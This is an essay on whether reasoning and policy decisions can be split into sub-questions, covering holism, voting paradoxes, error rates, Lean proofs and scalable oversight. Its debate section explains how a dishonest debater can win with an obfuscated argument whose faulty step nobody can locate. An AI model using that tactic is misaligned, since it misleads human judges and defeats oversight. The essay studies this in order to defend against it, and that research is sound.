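Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a consideration that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason at all in another, or even a reason against it. One of his examples is wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow. Considerateness usually counts in favour of an act, but Dancy says it gives us no reason to do this one. In his view, what the torturer is doing prevents his discomfort from counting at all, so there isn't even a small reason that his victims outweigh. Dancy thinks the same holds for reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if you know that you have taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to believe it is blue.

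If holism is true, separate scores cannot be relied on. Suppose the charge would move 5,000 commuters onto buses. If the buses have spare seats, this counts in favour of the charge. If they are already full, it counts against it, because people will be left waiting in the rain. The official, who can see the whole situation, gives these values to the four possible cases:

| | Buses have spare seats | Buses are already full |
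|---|---|---|
| Commuters stay in their cars | 0 | −1 |
| 5,000 commuters move to buses | +2 | −4 |

Moving the commuters improves matters by 2 in one column and makes them worse by 3 in the other. Now suppose one helper assigns a score *a* to what the commuters do, another assigns a score *b* to the state of the buses, and the official adds them. The difference between the rows would then be *a*(move) − *a*(stay) in both columns, since *b* cancels out. No choice of scores can make one number equal both +2 and −3. The helper who has to score "moves 5,000 commuters onto buses" without knowing about the seats will therefore get at least one of the two cases wrong, however good her judgment is. (It is a separate matter whether, in practice, a crude sum still does better than an expert's overall impression.)

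Critics of holism have a good answer to this example. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's cases involve reasons that are not ultimate. Moving commuters onto buses matters only because of its effects on the air and on waiting times, and cleaner air and shorter waits may be good whether or not the buses are full. If the helpers score these effects instead, the change of sign disappears. Crisp also thinks it hard to deny that some considerations always count the same way, such as the fact that an act causes suffering to a non-rational being.

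Crisp's reply helps with the direction of a reason, but the official still can't add the scores unless the reason's weight also stays the same. Dancy allows for facts that strengthen or weaken a reason without reversing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), a joke's being funny is a stronger reason to tell it when the mood is too sombre. £5 a day is always a cost to the cleaner who drives to work, but it may be a much more serious one if her rent has just gone up.

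Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge give a different reply. They argue that holism is compatible with general principles, because a principle can include the conditions under which a consideration counts. On their reading, Kant held that the happiness an act would bring is a reason for it if both that happiness and the means of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and no reason at all otherwise. Whether happiness is a reason then varies from case to case, as holism allows, yet one principle covers all the cases. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any such principle would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge respond that this depends on what goodness is. For example, if being good just is being a pleasure that isn't malicious, then it is no accident that pleasure counts except when it is malicious.

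McKeever and Ridge seem right that holism alone does not refute moral principles. If the relevant principle were known, much decomposition would still work too, because the official could write the conditions into the sub-question, as a mathematician lists the assumptions of a lemma. The official would tell the helper to check for spare seats before assigning a score. The sub-question would be longer, but the helper could still answer it without knowing the rest of the decision.

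To use the principle this way, however, someone has to have written it down. Dancy describes what happens when philosophers try to write one for promises. A promise is a reason to act, unless the promised act is immoral, or someone forced you to make the promise, and so on with "no obvious stopping point". The philosopher Richard Holton has suggested that moral principles contain an unspoken "that's it": if an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong. This may be a good account of what people mean by "lying is wrong", but a helper who sees only part of the situation cannot tell whether the rest contains another morally relevant fact.

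Selim Berker raises a further difficulty for holism. He argues that particularists, who deny that morality depends on principles, must also deny that any finite rule takes all the reasons in a case and gives the verdict. He thinks this makes it unclear what they mean when they say a reason "counts in favour" of an act. If Berker is right, there may be such a rule after all, but it need not be addition, and nobody has shown the official what it is.

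### How the split can favour an answer

So far the official has taken her three headings for granted. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber argued that the choice of headings is part of the dispute. They called the problems of social policy "wicked", meaning that they resist the methods that work on well-defined problems. One of their examples is crime in the streets. People blame it on too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity, and each explanation suggests its own remedy. A planner who has stated the problem precisely enough to divide it up has therefore largely chosen the solution.

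The same thing can happen with the charge. The headings "pollution", "trade" and "poorer drivers" lead the official to compare the city with and without a charge. If she had started by asking who should get the city's road space, she might have requested reports on bus lanes, parking and cycle routes, and the charge might have come out as one modest option among several. The number of headings matters too. If the helpers honestly score pollution at +3, trade at −2 and poorer drivers at −2, and the official adds the scores, the charge loses by one point. If a colleague had split the first heading into asthma, noise and road injuries, and the helpers had just as honestly given each +3, the charge would have won by five.

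In mathematics, a different split cannot change the answer. Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that there are infinitely many primes without using Euclid's list or his *N* + 1. He showed that if there were only finitely many, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … would be finite, which it is not. His proof needs different lemmas from Euclid's, but it could not have reached the opposite conclusion unless arithmetic were inconsistent. A mathematician who chooses a bad split wastes time or fails to find a proof, whereas an official who does so may get a confident answer that a different split would have reversed.

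Rittel and Webber went further and wrote that policies on social problems cannot be meaningfully correct or false, and that there is no objective definition of equity. The argument about headings doesn't depend on these stronger claims. The charge either would or would not reduce asthma, regardless of who asks. And even if there is a correct answer about fairness, an official who cannot tell which split leads to it has the same problem.

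#### Simon's reply

*The architecture of complexity* (Herbert Simon, 1962) takes an older and more optimistic view. It argues that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that their parts affect each other much more weakly than the elements within each part do.

Simon explained this with the example of a building. Its outside walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but one room may still be much warmer than another. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* for each degree of difference between them. In a square table of these rates, with the cubicles of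 each room listed together, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε.

In the short run, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behaviour, so once the cubicles in each room have reached about the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperature will change. Simon granted that very few conceivable systems are like this, but he thought that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are much rarer in nature. He also thought that departments in an organisation work rather like the rooms.

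He also gave an example of how much independence helps. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief can set them one at a time and needs about 500. This works only because the dials click and the right setting for one does not depend on where the others are. A city can't set a charge, a bus timetable and a parking fee one at a time in this way, because the right charge depends on how many buses there are.

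Simon's argument would apply to the official's question only if the charge's effects within each heading were much stronger than its effects between headings. This is plausible for the first month, when roadside air depends on traffic and weather and hardly at all on whether a shoe shop is about to close. But over ten years, shops may follow their customers to the ring road, and people may drive further to reach them. The helpers could still work mostly apart if they only needed to exchange a few totals, such as the yearly number of car trips into the centre. But the official would have to know which totals matter, and a detail like the midnight bus would not show up in any of them.

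The parts would also have to be separate. *Complex systems* (2011) objects that important social actors cut across the divisions. A business lobby group, for example, may influence both a government's policy and a healthcare system's strategy, so it does not belong inside either. Simon himself made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy. Traffic may be a similar exception in a city, because it affects the air, the shops and the journeys of poorer residents.

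Finally, the official's judgments of value would have to separate in the same way as the facts. Simon's results concern how systems behave, and they could be true of the city's air, shops and buses even if the importance of cleaner air depended on who was paying for it. His reply therefore supports dividing up the work of prediction, at least over short periods, much more than it supports dividing up the decision.

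### Two majorities for the charge and one against

But suppose everyone agrees on the headings and on how the answers combine. The city will bring in the charge if and only if it cuts pollution and the burden on poorer drivers is acceptable. This rule is as explicit as anything in Euclid. Three officials, A, B and C, decide by majority vote.

| | The charge cuts pollution | The burden is acceptable | Bring in the charge |
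|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

A majority thinks the charge cuts pollution, and a majority thinks the burden is acceptable, so under the agreed rule the city should bring in the charge. But B and C each reject one of the conditions, so if the officials vote on the charge directly, it loses by two to one. The group's majority judgments are therefore inconsistent, even though each official's judgments are consistent.

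The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges. A defendant may be liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and a panel can have a majority for each condition but a majority against liability. Christian List and Philip Pettit studied the pattern as a general problem of group judgment, under the name "discursive dilemma". In 2002 they considered voting rules that, roughly, accept any consistent opinions from the voters, count all voters equally, and decide every statement in the same way from the votes on that statement alone. They proved that when the agenda contains two statements and their combination, as here, no such rule always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments.

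The group can avoid this problem by voting only on the conditions and deriving the result, or by voting only on the result. Decomposition amounts to voting on the conditions, which is sometimes the better choice. Suppose each condition has a correct answer, and each official gets it right 70% of the time, independently of the other officials and the other condition. A majority of the three is then right about a given condition 78% of the time. If the charge meets both conditions, voting on the conditions approves it 61% of the time, while voting directly approves it 49% of the time. If the charge meets only one, voting on the conditions wrongly approves it 17% of the time, compared with 11% for the direct vote. The better method depends on whether wrongly rejecting a charge is worse than wrongly approving one. If the officials tend to make the same mistakes, having three of them helps less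 under either method.

The gap between the two methods can grow as the question is split further. With ten conditions and ten officials, each of whom rejects a different one, every condition has 90% support, but no official thinks the city should bring in the charge. In general, with *k* conditions, the group can be sure that a majority accepts all of them together only if more than 1 − 1/(2*k*) of the voters support each one. That threshold is 75% for two conditions and 95% for ten. In a tree of assistants, different people usually judge different steps, as they did in Ought's experiment with film reviews, so perhaps no one could notice that hardly anybody would accept the whole argument.

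We also can't tell from C's vote why he finds the burden acceptable. He doesn't believe that the charge cuts pollution, but he may have supposed that it does and judged the burden acceptable in return for cleaner air. Or he may think £5 a day is so little that it would be acceptable even if people got nothing in return.

None of this can happen if all the judges agree on every step. If A, B and C all accept both conditions, each must also accept the charge under the agreed rule, and if they all reject a condition, each must reject the charge. The group's opinions are then the same as each member's, which are consistent. Such agreement is normal for a finished proof. Two competent people who disagree about Lemma 2 look for the mistake rather than vote. If they cannot settle a step, they treat the proof as unfinished, and the theorem can wait. But the officials may have good reasons to keep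 disagreeing about what burden is acceptable, and while they disagree, drivers continue to enter the centre for free.

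## Mechanical verification: keeping errors from accumulating

So far, the official's helpers have made no mistakes in their own work. Real helpers do, and an argument with more steps gives them more opportunities. Suppose that an argument has *n* steps, that all of them must be right, and that each has the same chance *e* of being wrong, regardless of the others. One step is right with probability 1 − *e*, two steps are both right with probability (1 − *e*)², and the whole argument is right with probability

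(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With 100 steps, this comes to 90% if *e* is 0.1%, but only 37% if *e* is 1%. Even if someone gets 99 out of 100 steps right, a 69-step argument is as likely as not to contain a mistake. To make an argument ten times longer without making it less reliable, they have to cut the error rate to about a tenth.

One way to reduce *e* is to have several people judge each step and take the majority view. Suppose five judges each err on 10% of steps, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if at least three err. There are ten ways to choose three judges out of five, so the chance that exactly three err is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the chances that four or all five err brings the majority's error rate to 0.86%.

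| Who judges each step | Chance that a step is wrong | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 0.003% |
| Majority of five | 0.86% | 42% |
| Majority of eleven | 0.03% | 97% |
| Any number of judges, with a 2% chance of a shared error | At least 2% | At most 13% |

A shared error is a mistake that several judges make because they rely on the same flawed source or method. If all five judges look up the last bus in the same out-of-date timetable, they will all be wrong, and so will any further judges who use it. If each step has a 2% chance of containing such an error, the chance that 100 steps are all free of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, however many judges vote on each step.

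The error rate may also rise as problems get larger. EleutherAI had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, work out arithmetic expressions such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1) one operation at a time. It got 66% of them right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. If each extra level had been as risky as the first, the formula would have predicted 44% for two levels and 29% for three. EleutherAI suspected that the individual steps had become too complex for the model. Splitting the problems still helped, since GPT-3 got only 15%, 4% and 2% right when it had to answer in one step.

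The formula assumes that one wrong step ruins the argument. This is true of a proof, but an argument from evidence can often survive some wrong steps. Suppose five cities have tried a charge, the finding from each has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the official needs only three of the five to hold up. The chance that fewer than three hold up is again 0.86%, by the same calculation as for the judges. An argument from evidence can therefore survive an error rate that would ruin a proof of the same length, provided the findings don't share a flaw. Mathematicians need a very low error rate partly because a single wrong step ruins a proof.

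### How a proof assistant changes the error rate

With Lean, the chance that a mistake gets through hardly depends on the number of steps, because a small program at the core of Lean checks every one. The program rejects invalid steps even when they seem so obvious that a whole panel of expert judges would accept them. A bug in the program could let an invalid step through, but every Lean proof depends on that program, so users have many chances to notice a bug.

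The main remaining risk, which Chow and colleagues warned about, is that the formal statement doesn't mean what the user intended. If the chance of this is *s*, and we ignore bugs, the user has proved the intended result with probability 1 − *s*, whether the proof has 100 steps or 100,000. Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in a 249-page document in August 2026, each with a formal proof that a machine can re-check. A reader who trusts Lean and only wants to know whether the results are true can read the formal statements and definitions and skip most of the rest.

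A mistake in a statement can be as small as one character. Euclid's theorem implies that for every whole number *n* greater than 2, there is a prime greater than *n*. If someone types "<" instead of ">", the statement becomes that for every such *n* there is a prime less than *n*. This is also true, because 2 is always such a prime. Lean will therefore accept a very short proof of it, and the user may believe that Lean has certified Euclid's theorem.

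### Forty puzzles in ten-minute turns

An experiment in autumn 2018 shows what can happen when people have an automatic check on the final answer but none on the steps. The organisers, who had input from Ought, wanted to know whether people could solve problems in self-contained pieces. They recruited 103 programmers to work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematics and code. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared page of notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The relay continued until a player found an answer that the website accepted.

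The players started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The organisers thought that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32. But the players divided their time among all 40, and 15 of the puzzles had chains of five people or fewer, so those got at most 50 minutes of work each. On one unsolved puzzle, the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001.

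The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on a puzzle about "pandigital step numbers". These numbers contain all ten digits, and their neighbouring digits always differ by one. The code recorded the digits in each number, but one line wrongly entered the first digit as "False". That line was still there when the last player finished, and the organisers thought it had probably contributed to the failure. The website could show the players that an answer was wrong, but not where the mistake was.

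One player later recalled that, for a puzzle about primes, writing a fast test of whether a number is prime was a good ten-minute task because it didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. But finding a bug often required understanding both the puzzle and the code, and in a few cases the player spent the whole ten minutes reading. An intermediate check might have helped the 41 players. The only ten-digit pandigital step number is 9,876,543,210, so they could have run the code on ten-digit numbers and checked whether it counted exactly one. But thinking of this check required understanding what the code was for.

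The organisers warned against concluding much from the experiment. They called it exploratory, did not rigorously compare the teams with people working alone, and thought that players might have become better at dividing the work with practice. One organiser later added that it was unclear whether the difficulty lay in the puzzles, the teams or the software. The players also took turns at a whole puzzle, whereas in a tree of assistants each would have had a separate sub-question. The organisers concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient at these puzzles than the usual way of working. Still, the puzzles were mathematical and precisely stated, yet the players had no mechanical check on their steps, so a problem being mathematical does not guarantee such a check.

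### How mathematicians check proofs

Most published proofs are not mechanically verified. They are read by other mathematicians, who can miss errors. The objection that mechanical verification keeps errors from spreading in mathematics therefore applies only to a small and recent part of the field.

Checking even a single lemma often depends on an expert's opinion. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, inviting others to use AI to prove ten lemmas from the mathematicians' own unpublished papers. OpenAI initially claimed to have proved six. According to Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026), a mathematician soon found a problem with one proof, while the other five seem to have held up. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

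Human checking can still make *e* very small in mathematics. A reader who doubts a step can ask for it to be broken into smaller steps, and can keep asking until both sides agree on whether it works. This is also why formalisation is possible. The official can't count on reaching agreement with her colleagues this way, because smaller questions about whether a burden is acceptable may only uncover more disagreements.

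#### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, far more than experts could read quickly. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about three hours of computing each, and that many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI said that some of the unformalised results could contain problems, and promised to fix these quickly. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof.

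OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the three were in a group without Lean proofs. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims, and clarify assumptions and dependencies.

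These 17 manuscripts are just over 2% of the total, but they are only the ones in which someone found a problem in the first few days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Two of the three withdrawn papers relied on the third, so one wrong sign spoiled all three. Because that reliance was explicit, OpenAI could also tell which papers to withdraw.

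#### Two proofs of one theorem

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The model needed about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. But the mathematician Anders Hansen and his team show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the formal proof does not match the written one. They noticed this only after two weeks of close checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*.

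The theorem is probably true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. Someone who needs the result only as a lemma can use it even if the proofs are distinct. But if they are distinct, the Lean proof is no reason to trust the written argument, which people read to learn why the theorem is true. The mathematician James Maynard told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the written argument.

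Hansen also claims that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is harder than any computational problem, because prose can be ambiguous. This claim is about a method that would work for every possible text. It does not show that a careful mathematician will fail with a particular one, and the Carleson volunteers seem to have translated theirs well enough.

The formula matters most for long proofs that have no formal version. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. They wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Suppose for illustration that each page had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a mistake that the committee missed. The proof would then have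 only a 32% chance of being free of such mistakes.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

In each of these cases, someone who looked in the right place could see the mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder case, the obfuscated argument, which is a large argument that is wrong although nobody can single out the faulty step. Barnes had seen such arguments arise naturally in experiments on debate.

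The standard example comes from mathematics, where one can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If *p* is an odd prime, then dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2³⁰⁰³⁰ by 30,031, a number from Euclid's proof that equals 59 × 509, leaves a remainder of 21,335, so 30,031 is not prime. The Miller–Rabin test, which refines this idea, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such numbers.

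*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this difference. Let *x* be the product of two primes of 300 digits each, and suppose Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. He picks one, Alice divides that range into ten, and they repeat this for about 300 rounds, until they reach a single number, which almost certainly does not divide *x*. The judge does the division, finds that Alice is right about this number, and declares her the winner.

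In the earlier debate about the number of primes below a million, Alice made much the same moves, but Bob could count the primes in each half himself and name the false count. With *x* he would have to find a factor, and neither debater can. Yet Alice's claims are all precise, it is clear how they combine, and the judge can check the last one mechanically. So a debate can reach the wrong answer even when the question has all three properties that supposedly make mathematics easy to decompose, because someone also has to be able to find the faulty step.

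Lean would stop Alice, because she would have to supply a formal proof for every range, and none exists for the range with the factor. But an honest debater would also have to write out everything, which debate was meant to avoid.

Similarly, a consultancy might send the official a 400-page traffic forecast which concludes that the road charge would bring more cars into the centre. She may have good reason to think this is wrong, for example because traffic fell in every other city that tried a charge, and still not know which of the forecast's thousand assumptions to challenge.

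### Estimating errors instead of finding them

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address the problem by giving Bob an easier task. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high. She splits that subclaim further and Bob estimates again. Alice earns a reward if his new estimates differ from the old one in the direction she predicted, and the reward grows with the difference. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

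In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that each claim has a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range that doesn't contain it, where Bob's estimate was only 10 percentage points too low. If she splits that range into ten, his next estimates will be off by about one point. She therefore earns very little from her false claim, even though Bob never finds the factor.

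The main theorem shows that if Alice is honest, can answer all the subclaims correctly and has a stable argument, she earns a positive reward on average against any Bob. It also shows that if she is dishonest, some Bob can keep her from profiting much from false claims on average, using only moderately more computation than she does. This second result holds even if her argument is obfuscated or unstable. An unstable argument may therefore cause the method to reject a true claim, but it doesn't help a dishonest Alice.

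These guarantees have limits. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time. The results hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on a particular one. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him by a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the correct answers. Developers would have to hope that training produces him.

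An earlier version of the paper contained a mistake in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, and they became authors on the July 2026 version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also jokingly thank Lean for not accepting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### Would a decision about the charge be stable?

Stability means, roughly, that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose someone changes the answers to some of the subclaims at random, in such a way that each answer has a chance of at most *ε* of being changed. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, however they do this,

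P(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρε*.

A smaller *ρ* is better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. If there are 30 studies, 20 support the drug, and it loses its majority only if at least five of those are flawed. Choosing five of the 20 at random to be flawed always overturns the majority, and each study has a one in four chance of being chosen, so *ρ* is 4. But if a proof has 100 steps, all of them necessary, choosing one step at random to be flawed always makes the proof fail. Each step has a 1% chance of being chosen, so *ρ* is 100.

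The difference matters because the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With two levels, this is 1/64 if *ρ* is 4 but one millionth if *ρ* is 100, which is far too little to train on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, as an optimistic hope, that every relevant problem may be either a mathematical claim, which debaters could prove in Lean, or a claim that rests on a lot of noisy evidence, for which they could use prover-estimator debate. If that worked, an argument about policy or science would not need to resemble a proof.

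Many of the official's factual questions would probably meet the condition. If enough cities have tried road charges, the question of whether they usually cut pollution is much like the question about the drug. An argument can also be stable when it depends on a single point. If the conclusion depends only on whether the charge is legal, it is exactly as doubtful as that subclaim, and *ρ* is 1.

Close decisions are harder. Suppose the official lists 30 considerations of equal weight, and 16 of them favour the charge. If any one of the 16 were mistaken, the majority would be gone, so *ρ* is 16. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think we should be suspicious of arguments that depend so delicately on imprecise judgments, and for a scientific claim it seems right to wait for more evidence. But the official can't leave the question open, because doing nothing means deciding against the charge. Decisions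 that people argue about for years may often be this close, and they are also the ones an official would most want help with.

The more basic difficulty is that *ρ* depends on the rule for combining the answers. The theorem assumes a fixed procedure that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim, such as "go with the majority of the studies". Judgment-laden questions have no agreed procedure. One official may count the 30 considerations equally and find the decision very close, while another thinks three of them outweigh the rest combined and finds it easy. They can't settle whether the argument is stable until they agree on how to weigh the considerations, which is what they disagreed about in the first place.

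The theorem also assumes that the human judgments in the last round are correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they have not solved. If none of the judges has depended on a night bus, they may all underestimate how much losing their cars matters to the cleaners. Bob would then do best by predicting that mistake, and Alice would get no reward for pointing it out.

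## Best case, lower bound or hard case: what results in mathematics can show

A proof is easier to divide than a decision about a road charge, because its statements are precise, its dependencies are explicit and a program can check its steps. This leaves open how much results in mathematics can show about other questions. Supporters and critics of decomposition read these results in three ways, as a best case, a lower bound or a hard case, and often fail to distinguish them.

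Some treat mathematics as a best case, the domain where a method is most likely to work. If so, failure there would be strong evidence against the factored cognition hypothesis, and success would be only weak evidence for it. Others treat it as a lower bound, a minimum set by a known success. They argue that at least one body of deep reasoning decomposes, and so do the mathematical parts of other questions. One can also treat mathematics as a hard case. Proofs are long, a single mistake invalidates them, and finding them can take rare insight, so success there would be stronger evidence than the best-case view allows.

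### A ceiling and a floor

The same results can set a maximum on one thing and a minimum on another. Suppose a girl has only ever swum in a heated indoor pool, where she covers 50 metres in 40 seconds. She is unlikely to be faster in a cold lake, so her time in the pool sets a maximum on how well she swims. It also shows that she can swim in at least one place, which sets a minimum on the range of places where she can.

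Let *q*(*d*) be the share of questions in a domain *d* that people can answer well by decomposition, and say that decomposition works in *d* if this share is at least 70%. The best-case reading is that

*q*(*d*) ≤ *q*(mathematics) for every domain *d*.

The lower-bound reading is only that *q*(mathematics) is at least 70%, so decomposition works somewhere. If *q*(mathematics) is 95%, this reading and the best-case reading can both be true, whether *q*(policy) is 90% or 5%. One observed success is enough to support the lower-bound reading, but the best-case reading treats mathematics as a ceiling, which is an assumption about domains that hardly anyone has tested. Anyone who calls mathematics a hard case is questioning that assumption.

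The political scientist Jack Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, compares finding one real example of a theoretical claim to an existence proof in mathematics, which shows that at least one thing of a given kind exists. The lower bound is an argument of this type. It is hard to dispute, and it also applies to the official's decision. If 40,000 drivers a day each pay £5 on 250 days a year, the charge brings in £50 million. If a fifth of them stop driving into the centre, it brings in £40 million. A helper can do these sums without knowing what they are for.

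However, the lower bound may be low. The figure of a fifth comes from a forecast of what drivers will do, and knowing that multiplication can be decomposed doesn't show whether the forecast can be. The argument about fairness might take two years, compared with an afternoon for the calculations. The evidence for the lower bound is also stronger for finished proofs than for the search for them, since the volunteers on the Carleson project divided up a proof that other people had already found.

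### Most-likely and least-likely cases

Political scientists often have to draw conclusions from a single country or a single crisis, so they have thought about which cases are most informative. In 1975, Harry Eckstein proposed that researchers look for crucial cases. John Gerring explains in *Techniques for Choosing Cases* that a case is crucial in the strict sense if we could not be confident in the theory unless the case fitted it closely. Few cases are that decisive, so researchers more often use a weaker version. A most-likely case is one we would expect to fit the theory, given everything else we know, and a least-likely case is one we would expect not to fit.

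Surprising results are the most informative. If a theory succeeds in a least-likely case, where it was expected to fail, we can infer that it can succeed anywhere. Levy calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the song about New York. Conversely, a theory that fails in a most-likely case, where it was expected to succeed, will probably fail everywhere. Expected successes and failures should change our confidence only modestly.

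Gerring gives an example from Lily Tsai's research on village government in China. Tsai hypothesized that villages with strong religious or family networks are better governed. Li Settlement, in Fujian province, had such networks, but it was also poor and isolated, and no democratic institutions or higher officials held its leaders to account. It still had paved roads with drainage ditches, which are rare in rural China. The same roads would have been much weaker evidence in a rich village near a city, because other factors could have explained them.

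The predictions of rival theories also matter. Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis compared a model in which a government acts like one rational person with models based on organisational routines and on bargaining between officials. According to Levy, Allison presented the crisis as a most-likely case for the first model and a least-likely case for its rivals. Many of the rational model's predictions seemed to fail, which increased scholars' confidence in the other models. Similar findings from a study of budgeting would not have been surprising.

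The main rival to the factored cognition hypothesis is the view that only crisp tasks can be decomposed, meaning tasks with clear criteria of success, on which experts reliably agree. People who hold this view also expect decomposition to succeed in mathematics, so success there cannot be evidence against their view.

The labels depend on judgment. The political scientist Hertog calls the older literature's grounds for choosing cases to generalise from "relatively hazy". Two people can agree on every fact about mathematics and still disagree about whether it is a most-likely case for decomposition, because one is thinking of formal proofs in Lean and the other of Ramanujan's intuition.

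Researchers also disagree about whether calling a case most-likely or least-likely helps when the aim is to find out how something works. Rohlfing reports that Beach and Pedersen think the labels make no sense for that purpose. Whether or not they are right, what a success shows about other fields depends on why it happened. If the Carleson project would have failed without Lean to reject invalid steps, it is weak evidence about fields that have no such program, but it is stronger evidence if volunteers who only read each other's work would have done nearly as well.

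### Three hypotheses and one test

We can use made-up numbers to illustrate how far a result in mathematics should change our minds. Suppose we start by giving a probability of one third to each of three hypotheses: that reasoning decomposes nowhere, only in crisp domains, or generally. We then test whether people who each see only a small part of a hard mathematics problem can solve it together. If reasoning decomposes nowhere, they have a 10% chance of success, since someone might be lucky or know more than intended. Under the other two hypotheses, the chance is 90% rather than 100%, because even a sound method can fail in a badly run test.

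To update, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of the observed result under that hypothesis, then rescale the three products so that they add up to 100%. After a success, the products are in the ratio 0.1 : 0.9 : 0.9. These numbers add up to 1.9, so the general hypothesis gets 0.9/1.9, or about 47%.

| Reasoning decomposes | Before the test | Chance of success | After success | After failure |
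|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 33% | 10% | 5% | 82% |
| Only in crisp domains | 33% | 90% | 47% | 9% |
| Generally | 33% | 90% | 47% | 9% |

Success raises the probability of the general hypothesis by 14 percentage points and failure lowers it by 24, which is the asymmetry that Levy describes for a most-likely case. Success in mathematics is therefore some evidence for the general hypothesis, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. But success raises the probability of the crisp-only hypothesis just as much. A second success would leave each at just under 50%, and no number of further successes could raise either above 50%. Only "nowhere" becomes less probable, and hardly anyone believed it about finished proofs to begin with. If we had given it only 2% and each of the others 49%, one success would have raised the probability of the general hypothesis by less than a percentage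 point.

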